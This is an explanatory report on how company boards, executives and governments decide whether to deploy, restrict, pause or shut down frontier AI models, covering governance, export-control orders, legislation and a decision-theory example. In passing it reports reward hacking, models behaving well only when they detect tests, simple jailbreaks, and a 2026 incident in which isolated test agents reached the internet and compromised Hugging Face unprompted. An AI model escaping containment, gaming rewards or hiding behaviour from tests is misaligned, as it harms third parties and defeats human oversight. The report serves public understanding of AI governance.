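# How political and company leaders decide whether to deploy, pause or shut down a powerful AI project

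## What are the options, and who presses for each?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 the companies that build such models, including the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic, began to produce some that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software with little human help. That ability could help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal break into them. A chief executive or company board, or sometimes a minister or president, then has to decide what happens to the model. Officials, customers, investors and the company's own staff press for release, more testing or an end to the work.

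### How a frontier model is made and used

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages, starting with pre-training. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that record the strengths of the connections inside a large network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

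Post-training then shapes this raw model for use. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the model may find ways to earn high scores without achieving the intended outcome, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls "reward hacking". Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend.

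A case from July 2026 shows what misalignment can look like. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately lowered. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that about 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model working on tasks with software tools) found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them, without being told to, compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

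Misuse by people is a separate danger. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and it can be simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

Developers and outside groups test for both dangers before release, but test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass.

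After testing, a company may use the model internally without releasing it, or deploy it, which means making it available to outside users. When Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it built in early 2026, early signs pointed to very strong abilities, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results. The company therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Internal use began on 24 February. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic then decided, after staff had been using the model for weeks, to offer it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work.

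### The ladder of options

The options form a rough ladder, from the most open to the most final.

| Option | What stops | What goes on | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | Nothing | Public use, internal use, new training | A company can withdraw a model that it hosts; nobody can recall published weights |
| Restricted release | Use by the general public | Use by chosen partners, internal use, new training | Easily, by widening or narrowing access |
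| Retention for testing or internal use | All outside use | Testing, internal use, new training | Easily, as long as the weights stay secret |
| Pause in training | The chosen training runs | Use of existing models, other research, rivals' work | Easily, though the lost time does not come back |
| Permanent shutdown | The project's training, use and plans | Staff knowledge, rivals' work, perhaps stored weights | By taking up the stored weights; after deletion, only by training again |

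Full deployment can mean either hosting a model or publishing its weights. Most leading companies host their models, so users send requests to the company's computers and the weights stay there. The company can later tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 on a US government order and restored them within three weeks. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download. Websites that host the weights can remove them, which hinders casual misusers, but no later decision can stop a determined person who has already stored a copy from keeping it and stripping out the safeguards.

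After a company withdraws a hosted model, developers can still use the answers it has already given to train another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights are secret. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

A restricted release tries to get the benefit to defenders first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 initial partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The company invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. A company can also release one model at two levels of access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic released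 a model widely as Fable 5, with guardrails that pass requests about cybersecurity and biology to another model, and released the same model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5. The head start from a restricted release is temporary, and the company granting it does not control how long it lasts. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

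Retention keeps a model away from outside misusers, but the company can still use it, which carries risks of its own. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes heavy use inside the company for coding and generating data, and treats as its main threat a model that tampers with the organisation's own systems or decisions. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the Hugging Face intrusion came mostly from a model it had never released. Outsiders also see less of a retained model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can observe few signs of internal use, and that rules which apply once a company "deploys" a system may not cover it at all. A retained model could also be stolen, and thieves who took the weights could remove the safeguards, making the result something like publication. The *International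 AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

A pause is a stop meant to end, either at a set time or when a condition is met. OpenAI used both kinds after the July intrusion. It halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model was aligned. Resuming is technically simple because developers save snapshots of a model during training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project to build AI of general human ability, lists several natural places to stop: before pre-training, between pre-training and post-training, and before internal use. The drawback is lost time. OpenAI reported great cost and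 delays to its research, and its pause did not slow anyone else.

Permanent shutdown means ending a project with no intention of resuming it. It differs from retirement, which is routine. Companies retire old models because running many at once is expensive, and Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. But in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company had promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it puts to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, so a model retired on those terms can be used again. Deletion goes further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that allows for deleting a model and its components "as a last resort". Even then, the staff would still know how they built the model, and with enough money and computing power they, or whoever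 hires them, could probably build something similar.

A decision-maker who holds a model back can usually release it later, but one who publishes the weights cannot recall them. This is a sound reason to favor the more restrictive options when evidence is limited. Its strength depends on how much harm waiting does, which may be significant for a hospital with an unrepaired flaw in its systems.

### Stopping a model, a run or a project

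"Stopping the AI" can mean withdrawing a finished model from its users, halting one training run, or ending the whole effort. Any one of these can happen without the others, though public argument often treats them as one act. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, the order concerned access to them, not the training of new ones. When OpenAI paused its largest planned training run that summer, it continued smaller runs and work towards releasing its next model.

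Press reports of OpenAI's August pause show how the meanings get confused. The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, suggests that all training had stopped, but the article's first sentence says that the company paused some aspects of it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had described a still narrower pause in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), covering only those internal activities with its coming model, Astra, that did not yet meet new security rules. Testing of Astra's safeguards increased in the meantime.

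SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as ceasing to train a model and ceasing to operate the model and any derivatives under the developer's control. That is broader than most uses of the term, but it doesn't cover the staff, the research or the plans for a next model. It also covers only what the developer controls, and Perez locates much of the difficulty with AI agents where that control ends. Agents run across many companies' systems at once, so stopping them at one point may leave the activity running at another.

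Some proposals concern the speed of the whole industry rather than any of these stops. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported it as a request for help with a slowdown plan. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, in case they are needed. They did not ask anyone to change pace now, as Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

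### Who presses, and the best reason each can give

Most of those who press a decision-maker stand to gain or lose from the decision. Their reasons can still be good, and several of these people and groups have good reasons for more than one option.

The strongest argument for stopping a project on a security agency's word is that governments hold classified intelligence about threats that developers cannot see. An agency may therefore have grounds to treat a jailbreak as urgent when the company, looking only at its own tests, considers it minor. Agencies also defend government networks, so they can reasonably want early access to the same model for that work.

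An economic or science ministry's strongest argument for deployment is that delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify, such as patients whose treatment arrives later or researchers who go without a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is mostly about risks, says that AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education, and that governments that act too early can entrench ineffective measures. It also says that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed, so a ministry that cites the report in favour of deployment has to acknowledge that risk too.

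The military, as a customer, presses to continue because if a rival state will have the capability anyway, forces without it will be at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* found that American companies and policymakers share this fear of ceding the frontier to China. But armed forces also need systems that act only as ordered, and agents that break out of a test environment are poor candidates, so a military customer has as much reason as anyone to want more testing.

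Legislators can speak for people who would be harmed by an accident but have no say in the decision. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing their work. They argued that the companies were rushing to build highly capable systems before solving alignment and safety problems.

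Investors have committed money years in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors can fairly argue that income from deployed models has to pay for the computing power and for safety research. An investor who plans to hold shares for twenty years also has a reason to want thorough tests, because one catastrophe could destroy the company.

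Business customers have perhaps the most concrete case for release, at least in security. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When OpenAI announced limits on Astra's strongest hacking abilities, it conceded that they would also block some legitimate repair work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Companies selling such tools make the same case. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues that defenders should have advanced capabilities early because these spread quickly among competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue. The argument therefore also serves OpenAI's commercial interest, but its strength depends on whether capabilities do spread that fast.

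Safety staff are closest to the evidence, and their best reason for further testing is that evidence has often arrived late, so a few more weeks can change the assessment. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits that it discovered oversights late in the evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

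Whether a company supports a pause depends on whether its rivals would have to pause too. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that pauses alone may fall years behind and drop out of the leading group. Its pause also makes nobody safer, because the others carry on. That is a serious reason for refusing to stop first, and "Pacing the Frontier" accepts it, describing intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The same reasoning gives a company good grounds to support a stop that binds its competitors. Rivals also have a direct stake in one another's safety, as Hugging Face, itself an AI company, learned in July.

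## Who has the power to stop an AI project?

Stop authority is the power to halt training, use or release, not just to advise a halt. Formal authority doesn't guarantee that a stop will hold. A board can have every right to act and still back down within a week because its staff threaten to leave. Even an official with a doubtful legal claim can get a model withdrawn overnight if the company sees no safe way to refuse.

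### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, management makes the first decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the framework's governance appendix gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. The advisory group therefore has no power to stop a release, though overruling it would leave a record that the board could find.

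The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has the power to halt a release. Quartz reported in 2024 that the committee, newly independent of management, could join the full board in delaying a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the committee under the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors those agreements, notes that the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and that the commercial company must consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions.

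It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever used its powers. The company's *Update on safety and security practices* says that the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a 2024 model that the company then released. Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

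OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, including training runs and the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's judgments at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. "May" leaves open whether either body has to see a decision before it takes effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the August pauses as the company's own act and doesn't name a body responsible for them. Management may have made all these decisions without any pressure from the committee, so they don't show that the committee can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

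OpenAI also has a written rule, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, against deploying a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. The company publishes the framework to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable, partly by test scores and partly by what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a manager called the responsible scaling officer made the final decisions on deployment and shared them with the board. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed that number to rise in stages to a majority.

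Anthropic's trust cannot block a model. It can choose directors who might block one, or who might replace a chief executive who refused to, but that takes time. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There appears to be no public record of either the board or the trust forcing Anthropic to hold back a model. The company did keep Mythos Preview from the general public, but management made that decision itself, so the board had no need to overrule it.

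### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back

The best-known test of a board's power at an AI company began on 17 November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director himself. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he left the company that day. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who ran the subsidiary. The board gave little explanation beyond its statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

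Investors began pressing for Altman's return that weekend. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. On Monday it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

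The staff had a financial interest in the outcome, because a pending sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. In their letter, they instead accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and of failing to support their allegations with written evidence. They also alleged that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

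Late on Tuesday 21 November, four days after the vote, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat.

The directors had decided only to dismiss Altman, and nobody had asked them to halt a model. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner put more weight on safety. According to Quartz, one of her main concerns was that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about the company's safety procedures. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, nearly everyone who could build OpenAI's models was ready within days to move to a company with the computers to continue their work. A board that had ordered the work to stop would have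 faced the same threat. It might have done better by showing the staff evidence of a specific danger, which the directors did not do in 2023.

OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its governance. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. He joined the Safety and Security Committee when the company set it up that May, and left in September when the committee became independent. Under the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit appoints the commercial company's directors and can remove them. Two attorneys general also have agreements they can enforce if the company ignores the committee, which is outside support the 2023 directors lacked. Staff can still leave, and investors can still apply pressure.

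Boards at other companies can also give in to pressure, including from governments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in a scandal on 12 November 2026, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to do so.

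### A licence requirement used as a stop

No US federal law sets out when the government may halt a frontier model. An executive order of June 2026 created a review of new models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that companies take part by choice and that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Days later, on 12 June, the government acted outside this review and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company withdrew both for all users.

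The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under the Act, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department normally publishes a list of what needs a licence, but the Act also allows it to tell a single company, by private letter, that a particular activity now needs one because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The company must then stop that activity until it has a licence, which the department can refuse. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

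A second rule applies export controls within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, a company can break the rule by showing controlled designs to an engineer in California on a work visa. Permanent residents are normally exempt.

The two rules reach very far when applied to a hosted AI model. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Other companies had built the models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, any of which might pass a foreign employee's request to the model unnoticed. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers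 rather than try to sort users by nationality. If the order had lasted, it could also have slowed development, since a company with many foreign researchers would struggle to work on a model that those researchers may not access.

Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. There are several legal objections to it.

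The power to restrict exports by private letter may not fit the danger. Just Security describes these letters as a tool against weapons of mass destruction, while the reported worry in June was a jailbreak that helped users find software flaws. The government would have to connect the two or point to another provision. It is also unclear whether answering a question counts as an export. The regulations refer to releasing technology or source code, and a customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. The government could reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as working code for an attack, but that argument supports restricting those answers better than it supports restricting all access to a model.

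Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. An order of this kind does not cover American criminals, and a jailbreak works equally well for them.

The secrecy is a separate problem. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and Just Security points out that outsiders could not tell why officials had singled out the company's models or what it had to do to get them back. A court might not have helped quickly, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the ordinary rules companies use to challenge agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims.

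The argument for using export law is that it was already available. A private letter takes effect at once, can rest on classified intelligence, and is easy to withdraw; the government lifted this order within three weeks. In the chip trade, such letters have often come before public rules, so starting with a private letter need not mean permanent secrecy. Just Security, though critical, accepts that without broader safety regulation, Commerce may have no option except one-off private orders. The letter is defensible as an emergency measure lasting days if officials can show a link to the statute. It is much harder to defend as a lasting system of control, because it gives other companies no standard to meet.

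### Refusing to buy, and the powers of Brussels and Beijing

A government that buys from a company can also put pressure on it by cancelling contracts or declaring it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for companies whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. US procurement law lets the Defense Department exclude such a supplier from contracts for national security systems, including as a subcontractor. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026.

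A designated company can still train a model and sell it to others. The designation's effect depends on how much of the company's business comes from the government and from contractors who fear losing government work. Anthropic's designation did not stop the company from releasing more capable models that spring and summer.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more explicit power to intervene. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if it finds grounds for concern, request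 that the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power is mostly limited to the European market. The Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it gives the Commission no direct way to halt a training run in California. A company could also respond to a withdrawal request by pulling its model only in Europe. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk under European rules. This gives the Commission a legal counterpart in Dublin, though the people who decide on releases work in San Francisco.

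Chinese law also focuses on public access. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service for serious violations. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public in China, so on paper they do not cover a Chinese company's internal use of a powerful model, much as European rules do not cover research.

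### State laws that require disclosure, federal bills that could block a model

American states have passed laws before Congress, mostly requiring companies to tell the public and the authorities what they are doing. The table shows how much these laws differ from what federal legislators are now proposing.

| Law or bill | What the government can do, or could do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
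| California SB 53 | Fine a company for failing to publish or follow its safety framework, or to report an incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Fine a company for similar failures, with a shorter deadline for reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Require yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block a dangerous model, without setting binding safety standards | Under revision; the July version is in a House committee |
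| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release | New in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Test models inside companies, set binding standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a company to slow or shut down a system | In a House committee since July |

None of the three state laws gives an official the power to order a model off the market. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators agreed to drop that ban. The current law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New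 York RAISE Act* (2026).

Disclosure rules can still create a weak power to stop a project. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. OpenAI's framework promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, so breaking that promise would violate state law as well as company policy. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the income from a frontier model. The company can also drop the promise openly by rewriting the framework, provided it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

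Several federal bills would go further and create a power to stop AI projects. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to a summary by Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". That would reach further into a company than the European or Chinese rules. The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves the Secretary to decide what is impending. The orders would be temporary. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, puts the limit at about 45 days for a provisional order and generally 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew. In *With doomsday AI scenarios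 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), WLRN reported a proposal that would go much further, a permanent ban on building "superintelligence", which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September.

The July bill would also have overridden state rules. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November Trahan published a revision that would keep any state law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on to it.

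Two stronger proposals followed an earlier one in the first days of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to win approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, closing a gap in most existing rules. Its emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long at the present speed of AI development.

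They also say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's review of new models is officially voluntary. But if companies in practice wait for its consent, the government already has much of the power that the bill would grant, and can use it without a published standard or a clear route of appeal.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems shut down. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, which would be significant even for a leading developer. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to a weakness in the bill's scope, which covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.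 The July intrusion into Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that did most to prompt such laws.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to a Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to be imminent and foreseeable, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other department could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a limit because it was the target of the June order, though independent review would protect any developer from an arbitrary stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but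 weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A hearing would also delay any halt, and how much that matters depends on how quickly the judge could act.

Whichever version passes, the regulator will need people who can judge a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a proposed requirement for testing before release would work only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. An agency that fell behind would have to approve models it had not understood or delay models that may be harmless, and it would soon lose support either way.

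None of the federal bills is law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. They will still lack the 60 votes normally needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a president who has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Bills that do not pass by 3 January will lapse with the old Congress and have to be reintroduced. Until one passes, an American company's own managers are the people most likely to stop a frontier model. If they refuse, the federal government can fall back on export law and its purchasing power, though Congress designed neither for this purpose.

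## How can deploying, testing further and shutting down be compared?

Leaders deciding whether to deploy a project, test it further or shut it down can start with a standard method from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. For each option, they list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The total is the option's expected value, roughly the average result if someone could make the same choice many times.

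### An invented example

Suppose a company has built an AI system that has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Deploying the system is worth +100 if it is sound and −2,000 if it is flawed, and shutting the project down is worth 0. All these numbers are invented. The values could be in millions of dollars, and they count gains and losses to everyone, not just the person deciding.

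Expected value of deploying at once = (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 2,000) = −110

Shutting down is therefore better than deploying at once, even though the system is probably sound. Deploying becomes better than shutting down only if the chance of a flaw falls below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent, because one flawed system does as much harm as twenty sound ones do good.

The company can also test the system first. The test costs 10 and flags 80 per cent of flawed systems and 10 per cent of sound ones. If the test flags the system, the company shuts the project down. Otherwise, it deploys the system.

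| The system and the test result | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, passes | 0.81 | +100 | +81 |
| Sound, wrongly flagged | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed, caught | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed, passes | 0.02 | −2,000 | −40 |

The last column adds up to 41. Subtracting the test's cost of 10 leaves 31, so testing first is the best of the three options.

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone runs a test first, before subtracting the test's cost:

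Value of information = expected value of choosing after the result − expected value of the best choice now

Here that is 41 − 0 = 41, so the company should be willing to pay up to 41 for the test. The test has value because a pass allows the company to deploy a system that it would otherwise have shut down. Of every 83 systems that pass, 2 are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent, which is below the 4.8 per cent line.

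A weaker test may be worth nothing. If the test catches only 50 per cent of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 5.8 per cent, which is still too high to justify deployment. The company should then shut the project down whatever the result, so the 10 it spent on the test is wasted. If it deploys anyway because the system passed, its expected result is −29. A clean result justifies deployment only if the test catches more than 59.5 per cent of flaws, and the test repays its cost only above about 64.5 per cent.

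For readers who want to try other numbers, the general formula is:

Expected value of testing first = (1 − p) × (1 − f) × B − p × (1 − s) × L − c

In this formula, p is the chance of a flaw, s is the share of flawed systems that the test catches, f is the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags, B is the benefit of a sound system, L is the loss from a flawed one, and c is the cost of the test.

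### Keeping the option open

So far the company has had to choose today. It might do better to wait, especially if it can't undo one of its choices.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher objected that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain, and they worked out the basic argument for the case of wild land. Suppose an owner can develop a piece of land now or later, and nobody yet knows how much people will value it as wilderness. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it if people turn out to value it little, but an owner who develops it cannot undo the development if they turn out to value it highly. An owner who expects to learn more should therefore preserve the land in some cases where an owner who expects to learn nothing should develop it. This holds even for an owner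 with no particular dislike of risk.

The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea in 1974. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It can be written as:

Option value of waiting = expected value of waiting if new information will arrive − expected value of waiting if none will

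Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book. A company that builds a factory it cannot resell gives up the chance to see how the market develops before committing. It should therefore build only if the expected profit also covers the value of that lost chance. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares their option value with the one Fisher and Arrow had described. The two are closely related but not always equal, because Dixit and Pindyck's also includes gains from delay that are unrelated to learning.

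In the invented example, suppose that a better test will be available next year, which catches 90 per cent of flaws at the same cost and with the same rate of false alarms as today's test. Waiting for it is worth 81 − 20 − 10 = 51, compared with 31 for using today's test. If the company had no test, now or later, it would shut down and get 0, so the whole 51 comes from what it learns by testing. Today's test could already provide 31 of that, and the better test adds 20. Shutting down permanently today gives up all 51.

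That figure leaves out the losses from delay. Sound systems help nobody while they sit unused, and a rival may catch up. Waiting is still better than testing now if the year's delay destroys less than about 39 per cent of the value. The benefit of waiting longer is also limited, because even a test that caught every flaw would bring the total only to 71 if it still wrongly flagged one sound system in ten.

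Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos Preview, but it was waiting for better safeguards rather than a better test. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that holding models of this class back from general release until June had probably erased a significant part of a lead of several months. But he said the delay had let many companies secure their systems before such models became common.

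People often cite irreversibility as a reason not to deploy, but it can also be a reason not to shut down. The OECD points out that spending can be irreversible too, as when a fishing company buys boats that have no other use. An AI company that disbands a team and deletes a model's weights may have to spend the same money again to replace them. But the OECD's argument requires a real opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A company that stores a model for a year without studying anything gains no option value from the delay, and must protect the weights from theft the whole time.

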